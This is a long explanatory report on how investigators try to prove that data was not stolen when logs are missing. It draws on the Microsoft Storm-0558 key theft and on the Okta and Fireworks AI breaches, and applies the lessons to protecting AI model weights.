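# Proving that nothing was taken: breach investigations with missing logs, and what they mean for AI model weights

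## What it takes to show that data was not taken

In a breach investigation, specialists work out what intruders did inside a computer system and which data they copied. They draw on digital forensics. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency, defines this as the use of science and technology to find and examine digital traces and establish what happened in an information system.

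Investigators usually arrive after a theft and work from telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, such as logs, network counters and security alerts. Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the systems where its owner keeps it, leaves the original in place and unchanged, so it can be discovered only through telemetry or because the stolen data turns up somewhere else.

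One good record can establish that data was stolen, but to establish that none was, investigators need to account for every route a thief could have used. The records of those routes may be incomplete, already deleted or held by another company. Hospitals, banks and government departments all face this problem. So do frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the data they need to account for can include the models themselves.

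### Model weights and where they sit

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, plus a comparatively small amount of software that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model performs well. RAND, a US research institute, describes them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". The lab stores them in ordinary files, which can total hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough computing power.

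RAND points out that model weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and that a thief could exploit them directly. Copying them costs almost nothing, and the thief also escapes the filters and monitoring that the lab runs on its own servers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study and thought it plausible that within two years such models would matter for national security, for instance because malicious actors could use them to develop biological weapons.

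To answer its users, a lab has to load the model's weights into the memory of many machines at once. Those machines need specialised chips, power and cooling on a scale that few labs own. Labs therefore rent much of this capacity from a provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft whose data centres and software host customers' data or models. Some providers also sell access to a lab's model to their own customers, which puts more copies of the weights on machines that the provider runs.

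A lab cannot recall stolen weights or disable them the way a company can invalidate a stolen key. The thief can run the weights without contacting the lab, and the lab cannot count any further copies. By contrast, hackers who obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number used to sign login tokens, could forge logins only until Microsoft invalidated the key. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reports that Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

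### The steps of a theft and the records they leave

An investigator reconstructs a theft as a sequence of steps: the intruder gets in, gains privileges, reads the file, gathers the data in one place and sends it out. Real intrusions can skip or combine steps, but each step tends to leave a different kind of record.

Investigators first need to establish how an intruder got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the breaches that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, attributes 32% of intrusions to exploits, which are attacks on software flaws, and 11% to phone calls in which the attacker talks someone into giving access. The obvious place to look is the login log, which typically lists the account, time and network address of each sign-in but does not identify the person using the account. An intruder who has stolen a session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a user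 signed in, can look just like the employee it belongs to. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a router or remote-access gateway may never log in at all. Kutscher notes that these devices have little storage and cannot run the usual security tools, so investigators often find few traces on them.

The first account an intruder controls often lacks permission to open the weights. The intruder must then gain privileges, for instance by attaching a new set of permissions to an existing role. Logs of administrative actions record this. *Logging management events* (2025), from the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives that operation as an example of what these logs contain. They also record the creation, modification and deletion of resources such as machines and storage areas. If the intruder starts with the password of an engineer who already has access to the weights, no new privileges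 are needed and the administrative log contains nothing unusual.

Reading the file is the step that matters most, and customers often have no record of it. AWS's *WKLD.07* warns customers who store sensitive data that administrative logs do not capture reads of individual files. Recording those reads takes a separate log, which customers have to switch on and pay extra for, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. They also have to choose what it covers. The same documentation lists a read of a file in ordinary cloud storage and a read of a disk snapshot (a saved image of a whole disk) as different types of event, so a lab that logs only the first could miss someone reading the weights from a snapshot. Copying the weights out of the memory of a machine already running the model need not produce a new read event of either type.

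An investigator with a complete read log still has to pick out any theft from many legitimate reads of the same file. The lab's own servers read the weights whenever they start up, perhaps under the same account a thief would use.

In a large theft, the intruder usually gathers the data on one machine or in one storage area, and may compress, encrypt or split it before moving it on. No log is dedicated to this step, so the investigator checks the administrative log for a new storage area, the file log for large writes if it records writes, and the machines themselves for leftover archives or sudden drops in free space.

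The last step is sending the data out, and the main evidence of this is the network flow record. AWS's *Flow log records* describes it as a line of text about one stream of traffic during a set interval, with fields such as source, destination and protocol. A flow record can also include the number of bytes, which is useful when the stolen object is very large, but it does not include the content. If a record shows that 800 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address, an investigator still has to argue from size and timing that the data were the weights. A slow transfer is harder to spot, because 800 gigabytes spread evenly over nine days needs only about 8 megabits per second, roughly what two high-definition video streams use.

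An intruder with working credentials for the storage service can also download the file directly to his own machine. This reads the file and sends it out in a single step. The traffic never crosses the lab's rented network, so the lab's flow records contain no trace of it.

### Who holds which records

Showing that data was not taken is harder when no single party holds all the records. In a rented data centre, the customer sees what happens inside its own account, while the provider sees that account from outside and all the infrastructure it runs on.

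| Record | What the customer can hold | What only the provider can see unless it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Login logs | Sign-ins to the customer's own accounts | Sign-ins by provider staff; the workings of the service that issues login tokens |
| Logs of administrative actions | Changes inside the customer's own account | Changes to the machines and software beneath that account |
| Logs of individual file reads | Reads through the storage service, if the customer switched the log on | Access by provider staff or internal systems |
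| Network flow records | Traffic through the customer's own network interfaces, if the customer set this up | Traffic elsewhere in the provider's network and at its outer edge |
| The provider's internal logs | Extracts | The full set |

The customer's side of this depends on preparation. AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* explains, for example, that flow records exist only once the customer has created a flow log and chosen where to send the records.

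Some providers let customers see some of the records in the right-hand column. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes two logs, one of actions by the customer's own people and one of actions by Google staff who access the customer's data. Each entry in the second log gives the resource, action, time and reason, along with the staff member's location, employer and job category. Customers can learn much more from this log than they otherwise could, but it covers only staff access. An intruder who has broken into the provider's own systems may not use the channels it records.

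The Cyber Safety Review Board found that, in the Microsoft intrusion, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. The board recommended that every access to a customer's business data, including the provider's own, produce logs that the customer can see. An outsider may have trouble even learning which internal logs exist. Nextgov's *NIST Calls for Standards to Improve Forensic Capabilities in the Cloud* (2020) quotes NIST's finding that such details are "opaque except through the testimony of representatives of the Provider", and that those representatives often lack detailed knowledge of the technology.

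Organisations also lose records by deleting logs after a set retention period. If this period is shorter than the dwell time, which is the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery, the logs from the start of the intrusion will be gone before anyone looks for them. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases but 122 days for espionage. Under a common 90-day retention policy, logs from the first 32 days of an espionage intrusion of median length would be gone by the time it was discovered. Intruders can also delete logs themselves, a possibility Herman and colleagues raise.

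### Four statements that sound alike

Most people learn of a breach from a short notice. This Week in Security's *How to read and understand a data breach notice*, by a journalist who has read thousands of them, calls most of them barebones. Notices this short tend not to distinguish between four different statements. Suppose a lab called Larkfield discovers that an intruder spent nine days in its cloud account.

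*The attackers took the data.* Larkfield might write, "On 4 March the intruder copied our model weights to a server abroad." Records of a file read and an outgoing transfer of the same size would support this claim, as would finding the files on the intruder's machine. With either piece of evidence, gaps in the other logs hardly matter.

*The attackers could have taken the data.* Larkfield might say, "For nine days the intruder controlled an account with permission to read our weights." This claim is about permissions and network routes, so Larkfield can often establish it from how its systems were set up, without any read logs. It doesn't show whether the intruder used that permission.

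*We found no evidence that the attackers took the data.* Larkfield's version, "We have reviewed our logs and found no sign that anyone copied our weights," describes the result of the lab's search. It would be true whether the lab had examined a complete log of file reads or had never switched that log on. *The Absence of Evidence in Breaches* (2015), an essay by the security company Rapid7, makes the same complaint that "no evidence" can come from a team with plenty of data and good reason to think a theft unlikely, or from one that collects nothing an investigator could use.

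*We have evidence that the attackers did not take the data.* Larkfield's notice reads, "Our log of file reads covers all nine days, the intruder could not alter it, and every read of the weights came from our own servers on their normal schedule." This is a negative finding, a conclusion that something did not happen. Its strength depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a theft would have left a record that investigators can still read. The notice is far better than the previous one, but a careful reader would still ask about disk snapshots, the memory of running machines and the provider's own staff.

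Rapid7 would like to see more statements of this last kind but concedes that they are unlikely. A well-prepared team will more often report that attackers reached only a certain set of data. Such a report also includes a negative finding about everything outside that set, which needs the same support.

The second and third statements are often both true of the same breach, so whether a company alarms or reassures its readers can depend on which one it publishes. People who deal with breaches disagree about when someone can conclude the fourth statement from the third. Some think a competent and diligent search that finds nothing is enough. Others apply a presumption of access, which treats whatever an attacker could reach as taken until someone shows otherwise. Still others think the conclusion that nothing was taken can be supported only by controls the owner built before the breach, such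 as logs an intruder can't reach or a cap on how much data can leave the network.

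## Storm-0558: the stolen key whose route out was never established

These disagreements matter most when the records of a theft no longer exist, as Microsoft discovered in the summer of 2023. Storm-0558 was Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government (it has called the group Antique Typhoon since August 2024). In May and June 2023, the group read the email of senior US officials by forging logins with a Microsoft signing key. Investigators later worked out in detail how the group used the key, but never established how it got the key. Nobody doubts that a theft took place, so the case offers rare evidence of how little trace a real theft can leave.

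### What the key could do

When someone signs in to an online service, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to, say, a mail server. The identity system signs the token with a private key, and the mail server checks the signature with the matching public key. As Microsoft (2023) explained in a technical analysis on 14 July, the server accepts any token that passes this check. Whoever holds the private key can therefore create tokens in any user's name without knowing the user's password.

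Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed doing so. Staff rarely replaced consumer keys, which they did by hand, and they stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No automatic alert warned the responsible teams that old keys were still in use, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

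A consumer key should not have opened the mailboxes of companies and governments. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the flaw that allowed this to a service, introduced in September 2018, that published the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one place. The mail systems began using it in 2022. Their developers assumed that a standard software library would check which kind of key had signed a token, but the library did not. The board found that the key and this flaw together allowed the group to open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

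Storm-0558 used this access selectively. The board counts 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, then US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks the group held back from more targets partly to avoid detection.

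### How the State Department noticed

A Microsoft customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion before the company did. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence. Staff had used the log to list the applications that normally accessed the department's mailboxes, and the alert went off when access departed from that pattern. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, credits the detection to both the log and this baseline of normal activity.

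The intrusion could still easily have been missed, because the alert had produced false alarms before and the activity behind this one could have passed for normal. The board heard that few organisations analysed the log in any detail because it is so large. Paying for the licence would not have been enough without people who knew how to use the data.

CISA later tested the log by imitating the theft. It copied the group's method of extracting mail but used tokens it had generated itself, because forging them would have required the stolen key. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. This is unusually good evidence about detection probability because CISA reproduced the extraction and checked that the record appeared, but it only helps customers who had the log.

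The Commerce Department did not have this log. Microsoft could turn it on, but could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access as early as 6 June. British victims also lacked the log, and the board found that this made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft initially reported three affected accounts to the centre and later found more victims.

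Even the State Department's monitoring did not find every compromised account. Its staff had identified six by 19 June and found six more between 21 and 24 June. A thirteenth came to light only later, through analysis of a server disk image that the government had obtained by legal process on 21 June from the US company hosting the hackers' machines. The board does not explain why the department missed this account, even though by then the department knew it was under attack, had the best log available and was getting help from Microsoft and the National Security Agency. Without the disk image, it would presumably have reported twelve accounts, believing that was all of them.

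### Tracing the forged tokens

Microsoft's investigators first assumed, wrongly, that the hackers had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices. On their advice, the British centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices. Microsoft dropped the assumption when its analysts compared the credentials used in the mail system with its logs of issued tokens and found no match. They then suspected a stolen enterprise key, but established on 26 June that a consumer key had signed the tokens.

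This made the rest of the search much easier. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could look for that combination everywhere and attribute every instance to the group. After they withdrew the key, any further attempt to sign with it was also hostile, and the group kept trying. Microsoft also obtained the software the group used to sign its tokens. The board reports that Microsoft believes it knows the precise number of targeted individuals. That seems plausible for the period its logs covered.

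None of this helped with the theft of the key. Each forged token could be recognized by its signature, but copying a key may leave nothing unusual except an entry in an access log, if a log was kept and survives.

### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key. Some were remote, such as a quantum computer able to break the underlying cryptography, or an insider who took the key while Microsoft was creating it. Teams worked on each hypothesis, and the board describes three tasks that Microsoft set them:

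- prove how the theft occurred;
- prove that it could no longer occur in the same way;
- prove that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today.

This is a sensible way for a team to organise an investigation when it may never find the answer. The team can work on prevention and detection without old records, for instance by trying to move a test key out of the signing system and seeing whether anything blocks the attempt or raises an alarm. But proving how the theft occurred requires evidence from the time, and the board found that Microsoft did not have the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the group had stolen the key. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft described its work on the hypotheses as ongoing.

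Testing today's defences also protects only against routes that somebody has thought of. If the group took the key by some other route, Microsoft could close all 46 and still be exposed. The board had this kind of problem in mind when it judged that losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than losing one by known means, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the route that was used.

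Microsoft looked for direct evidence of the theft but found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, no breach in the perimeter of the signing system and no indication of a malicious insider. It also began scanning its network for stray copies of the key. Every search the board reports on found nothing, although the key had certainly been stolen. If the group had never used the stolen key, Microsoft could have searched the same records and truthfully announced that it had found no evidence of a stolen signing key.

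The theft came to light because the intruders used the key on Microsoft's own servers, where a customer noticed the results. A thief who ran stolen model weights on their own machines would give the lab no such clue.

### The crash dump that nobody found

Microsoft thinks the 2023 intrusion is probably connected to an earlier one, because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. The board notes that Microsoft has no direct evidence of a connection. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, who then received credentials for Microsoft's corporate network. Between April and August 2021 the group captured one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to enter the network and access documents. Microsoft judged that the group was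 looking for information on identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation for the theft. According to Microsoft, a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a saved copy of the failed program's memory. Such dumps should not include signing keys, but a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of operations, had caused this one to include the key. Staff believed the dump contained no key and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging network connected to the internet, where a scan for credentials also missed the key. The compromised engineer's account had access to that network. Microsoft acknowledged that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs showing the exfiltration, but it called this the most probable way the group had acquired the key.

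On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above the original text, which most readers would have taken as settling everything except the last step.

| Point | Account of 6 September 2023 | Correction of 12 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The crash dump | A dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| The race condition | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment |
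| The move to the debugging network | It happened, in line with standard practice | Nothing prohibited such a move at the time, so it could have happened |
| The investigation | Concluded | Continuing |
| The favoured explanation | The group took the dump through the engineer's account | Operational errors let key material out, and the group reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account |

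The September version lacked evidence only for the final act of copying. After the correction, Microsoft had no evidence that this key had ever been in a dump or had left the signing environment by mistake, so its account was only a possible chain of events. Log retention may explain why Microsoft could not show the exfiltration, but not why it described a dump containing the key when it had not found one.

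In November 2023, Microsoft told the board that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and that it was considering an update but had not decided. When the board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and it published the correction a week later, as the board was finishing its review. That was more than six months after the original post and about four months after Microsoft had admitted the error to the board.

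Early in the review, Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, and it has the better argument. A customer deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud would want to know whether the company had found out how the key was stolen, and for six months its public answer was wrong. Microsoft's view has some merit, because the correction did not change the list of victims or what customers needed to do, and Microsoft stressed in it that its leading hypothesis and the known impact were unchanged.

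It is also unclear how confident Microsoft was in the crash dump theory. The board reports that, having found no such dump, Microsoft no longer considered the theory more probable than the others. Yet in its correction, Microsoft described a "leading hypothesis" that sounds much like the old one. The two accounts are compatible if "operational errors" includes mistakes other than a crash dump, but few readers of the correction would have noticed the difference.

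### What remains open

The date of the theft is as uncertain as the route. The key existed from 2016, and the first misuse that Microsoft has reported was in May 2023, so the theft could have happened at any point in about seven years. That range would narrow to a few months if the key was stolen during the 2021 intrusion.

Nobody has established whether the group took other keys. Microsoft (2023) wrote on 11 July 2023 that it had "no indications" that the group had used enterprise keys or any other consumer key, but the group could have taken keys without using them. The board regards it as unresolved whether the group accessed other keys and sensitive data. Microsoft probably cannot resolve this from its records, since they did not show the theft of the one key it knows was stolen.

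Microsoft therefore made the question less important by revoking every consumer signing key that had been valid at the time of the incident and issuing new ones from a better protected system. It also replaced enterprise keys, according to the board. This should have made any other signing key the group had copied useless, but it had no effect on other kinds of data the group may have taken.

Microsoft dated the start of the email intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, beyond the 30 days for which logs were normally kept. When the State Department noticed the anomalies on 15 June, a 30-day log would have reached back to 16 May, one day after Microsoft's start date.

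Microsoft's date has some independent support. Microsoft first saw one of the group's token-replay servers on 15 May, and a server of that kind suggests a new operation. But the same analysis says the group *shifted* to these servers in mid-May, and it lists proxy servers the group used from 9 March. The proxies may have served some other purpose. It is safest to treat 15 May as the earliest demonstrable date of access.

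### "If you have not been contacted"

Microsoft wrote in its post of 11 July that it had contacted all targeted or compromised organisations directly, and that if a customer had not heard from it, "our investigations indicate that you have not been impacted". This is a negative finding about a vast number of customers, almost none of whom could check it. In a companion post the same day, *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023), Microsoft also reported finding "no evidence of further access" after its countermeasures.

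For organisations, the assurance was well supported. Tokens signed with the wrong kind of key have no innocent explanation, and investigators could search for them across Microsoft's systems whether or not a customer had paid for extra logs. Microsoft first estimated that about 25 organisations were affected, and the board later reported 22. In November 2023 Microsoft told the board that the number of affected customers had not changed.

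The wording covered more than the search could establish. The search could find forged tokens signed with the 2016 key only within the period of the surviving logs, so it could not rule out earlier access. A stolen enterprise key would not have produced the same mismatch, so detecting its use would have required a different search.

The key might have given access to more than email. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could sign tokens for many types of application. Microsoft told the board it was confident, based on log analysis and its tracking of the group, that only Exchange Online was affected. That may well be correct, but CISA found that Microsoft had published too little about what else the key made possible. The evidence would have better supported an assurance limited to "forged access to your Exchange Online mail since mid-May".

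Individuals had less reason to take the lack of a notice as a sign that their accounts were untouched. Microsoft's companion post mentioned "a small number" of related consumer accounts, which the board later put at 503. Microsoft notified 63 prominent people in Britain between 4 and 14 July, so some of them may not yet have received a notice on 11 July. Other victims received a notice but took it for spam. Congressman Bacon got an email prompting him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. A month later the FBI told him that hackers had been in his account. The FBI eventually decided to notify every identified account owner itself.

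### The board's criticism and Microsoft's reforms

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have occurred, and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other providers. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 Operation Aurora attack, which researchers connect to the same group. Where possible, Google now records each login credential it issues in a database, so a forged credential has no matching entry.

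The board recommended that providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It said ten years or more may be appropriate for some valuable logs. Providers should also supply logs of access to customers' business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default. The board also asked providers to be open early in an investigation about what they do not know, and to correct significant errors promptly.

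The House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025) records a June 2024 hearing at which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every finding. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out there that it was still not known how the hackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft has since changed what it records and for how long. The board's report says that the company had charged extra for detailed logs "until recently". In November 2023, Microsoft launched a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes a two-year retention period for the audit logs of Microsoft's identity systems, which covers the whole life of current signing keys. TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative* reports wider access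 to audit logs for Microsoft 365, the product family that includes Exchange Online, and two-year retention across the company's services. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) described engineering teams as still adopting the two-year minimum.

When the State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June 2023, a two-year log would have reached back to 16 June 2021. That would have covered roughly the last two months of the 2021 intrusion but missed the crash that April. The board's rule would have preserved the key's entire history from 2016. Microsoft's arrangement for its identity logs is much closer to that rule than a flat two-year limit, because it ties retention to the life of the key. Microsoft now also replaces these keys automatically, which should keep their lives short.

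Microsoft has also made the keys harder to steal. It moved them into hardware security modules, which are separate devices for storing and using keys, and into protected areas of Windows. It then moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, which are rented machines with stronger isolation. In April 2025, almost two years after the discovery, Microsoft wrote that these changes help to block the attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used", so it was still relying on suspicion.

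Two more recent Microsoft publications do not mention Storm-0558. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The accompanying announcement, *Securing our future* (2026), counts more than 350 detections (automatic checks for signs of an attack), including more than 100 added this year. Microsoft does not appear to have published proof of how the key left its network, more than three years after a customer noticed that somebody was using it.

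## The view that a diligent search finding nothing is enough

In July 2023 Microsoft told most of its customers that Storm-0558 had not affected them, because a search for forged tokens had found none in their accounts. Breached companies, and the incident responders and lawyers who work for them, usually defend a negative finding this way. Their view, the search standard, is that a company may conclude that nobody took its data once competent people have carefully examined the available telemetry and found no sign of theft.

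### The case for trusting a search

NowSecure, which tests the security of mobile apps, has described such a search. Attackers had planted malicious code in software packages maintained by another company, Postman, and one of these packages ran in one of NowSecure's automated build systems. NowSecure searched all its projects for the malicious packages and found only that one. It worked out which passwords and access tokens the package had exposed, revoked them and confirmed that none related to customer accounts. It then searched the relevant access logs and found no unauthorised activity connected to the exposed data. Since the package was open source, the investigators also knew what code had run.

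The parts of this search support one another, because a gap in the access logs matters much less if the exposed tokens could not open customer accounts. A sceptic could still ask who decided which logs were relevant, but NowSecure has given customers enough detail to raise that question.

Defenders of the search standard point out that investigators can report only what they find. Nobody can examine a log the company never kept, and no investigation can exclude an intruder who left no trace. A company that waited for certainty would never reassure anyone, even after a breach in which it had good records and the attackers took nothing. Customers would then learn no more from a careful company than from a careless one.

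They are also right that if a theft would very probably have left a record, and a competent search for that record finds nothing, theft becomes much less likely. Doctors reason the same way when a sensitive test comes back negative.

The evidence is easiest to get when attackers would have had to change something. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, reported an intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, but it was still assessing whether the intruders had affected customer data. It was right to treat these questions separately, because a company can check for tampering long afterwards by comparing a file with a trusted earlier copy, but that comparison can't reveal a theft.

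Some breach laws offer support for the search standard. Under section 899-aa of New York's General Business Law, a company must notify people if it reasonably believes that someone has accessed or acquired their private information without authorisation. To decide whether someone acquired the information, the company may consider signs that the person possesses it, has downloaded or copied it, or has used it. The law's list of signs is not exhaustive, but a search might find any of them. A lawyer whose client has searched diligently and found none can fairly argue that the client need not announce a theft.

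Lawyers also like the wording for a more defensive reason. "We found no evidence" remains a true account of the search even if evidence turns up a month later, when "the attackers took nothing" would be false. This also makes the wording less useful to customers, since it commits the company to so little.

Announcing thefts that did not happen also does harm. In January 2022, hackers took control of a support engineer's workstation at a contractor for Okta, which runs login systems for other businesses. In March, Okta announced that the breach might have affected up to 366 customers, because the contractor had accessed that many customers' accounts during the period in question. Four weeks later, *Okta Concludes its Investigation Into the January 2022 Compromise* (David Bradbury, 2022) reported the forensic finding that the hackers had controlled the workstation for 25 minutes and accessed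 two customers' accounts. The other 364 customers had spent a month with reason to think that hackers might have been inside their login systems.

False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives this as a reason not to notify individuals of every breach. If a lab wrongly announced that its model weights had been stolen, a government might respond to a threat that did not exist, and people would have less reason to believe the lab's next announcement.

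### A ransomware case in which the search was enough

The board has also described a breach in which it accepts that nothing was taken. The opening example in its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) is a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a small manufacturing company's files and demand payment to unlock them. The company investigates and determines with certainty that the attackers did not exfiltrate any data. In the board's view, the company needs to document the breach internally but does not have to notify the regulator or the people whose data it held.

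The example relies on several conditions:

- The company has logs of all data leaving its network, including outgoing email.
- These logs show no outward flow of data at all during the attack, and the company knows when the attack took place.
- Its detection systems provide further evidence, and an outside security firm helps to analyse it.
- The company had already encrypted the data itself, and the attackers did not obtain the key.

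The encryption matters more to what the company must do than to whether a theft occurred. The board observes that attackers could not read any data they might have taken, at least for now, so a mistaken finding of no theft would have harmed the company's clients and employees very little. A lab does not have this protection if an intruder copies its weights in readable form.

In the board's next example, an agricultural company has comparable logs and reaches the same finding, but its data was not encrypted beforehand. The board warns that sophisticated malware can edit log files to remove its traces. Unless the company forwards its logs to a central server, it cannot treat a missing entry as proof that there was no exfiltration, however thorough its investigation. A diligent search that finds nothing is therefore enough only if the logs are complete and the attacker could not have altered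 them.

A frontier lab would struggle to produce the same evidence as the manufacturer, whose logs showed no outgoing data. A lab that serves a popular model sends answers to users all day, and its investigators would have to distinguish a theft from that traffic. But the size of the weights would make their theft easier to detect than the theft of the manufacturer's records on a few dozen people, which could have fit in one email.

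### Okta: a complete log and a filtered report

In 2023 Okta made the opposite mistake and reported too little. Between 28 September and 17 October an intruder used a stolen account to read files in Okta's customer support system. Some of the files were recordings of browser sessions that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting. The intruder used session tokens from these recordings to take over the sessions of five customers.

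Two customers, 1Password and BeyondTrust, alerted Okta within days. Okta investigated for 14 days without identifying any suspicious downloads, although its system had logged them. Bradbury explained why in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023). Opening a file through a support case generates one type of log event, and going straight to the system's Files tab generates another. The intruder had used the Files tab, but Okta's investigators had begun with the logs linked to support cases. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave them a network address that the intruder had used, and they found the downloads by searching for it.

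On 3 November Okta reported that the intruder had accessed files associated with 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. But the intruder had also run and downloaded reports from the support system, and Okta had misjudged what one of them contained. After publishing its findings, Okta rechecked its work by recreating the reports by hand. Its investigators noticed that the intruder's copy of one report was larger than the copy they had generated earlier. They had left on the filters that came with the report, and the intruder had removed them. When the investigators ran the report without filters, the size of their copy came much closer to the size logged for the intruder's download.

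The unfiltered report listed the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, so at the end of November Okta announced that the intruder had obtained data on nearly all customers of its main products. For 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact details in the report were a name and an email address, which made this much less serious than a theft of passwords. But many of them administered their companies' login systems, and attackers could now send them convincing fake messages.

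Okta had enough logs, including a record of the intruder's downloads and of the size of the report. Its investigators went wrong by assuming that an intruder would reach files through support cases and leave the filters alone.

Okta deserves some credit for finding its own mistake about the report and announcing it within four weeks of its earlier account. A defender of the search standard could fairly say that investigators should report what they have, keep looking and correct themselves, as Okta did. But exposing the mistake took only a comparison of two file sizes, which Okta could have made before telling more than 99% of its customers that they had nothing to worry about.

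### Fireworks AI: two breaches and two bulletins

Fireworks AI runs open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 business customers, and also lets customers train their own models. It suffered two breaches in October 2026.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered a breach involving its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company reported in its first bulletin that an intruder had used these credentials to reach the settings for model evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These settings included access keys that customers had stored as secrets. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates the bulletin to 9 October.

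The breach at an outside cloud provider came later, on 23 October, when attackers hit the company, which hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, according to Fireworks' account quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), an intruder went through that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". In an update on 9 November, Fireworks described this breach and gave new findings about the credential breach from its investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks.

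| Subject | First bulletin, 9 October | Update, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' secrets | Access in a limited number of accounts | Access in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing information | No sign of access | Access confirmed |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Access in a limited set of accounts |
| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Access to incomplete models in a limited set of accounts |
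| Live requests to models | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

Published accounts disagree about which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were accessed in the credential breach. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) also lists the models separately from the events at the cloud provider. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, instead places them in the cloud-provider breach. The credential breach is better supported, because Bloomberg's reporters explicitly connect the finding to the investigation of that breach. In either case, these were unfinished models belonging to Fireworks' customers, not a frontier lab's weights.

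How the intruder reached the models affects how to judge the October bulletin. If the intruder had reached them only through the cloud provider, the bulletin would have been right about the models, whatever it may have missed about account and billing information. If the intruder reached them through the credential breach, as seems likely, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models in a breach that turned out to include them.

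Even so, the bulletin may have been accurate about the models when Fireworks published it, three days after the discovery. None of these accounts includes the date the intruder accessed the models, so it could have been after 9 October. But a customer who took the bulletin to mean that their models were safe would have been relying on a few days of searching.

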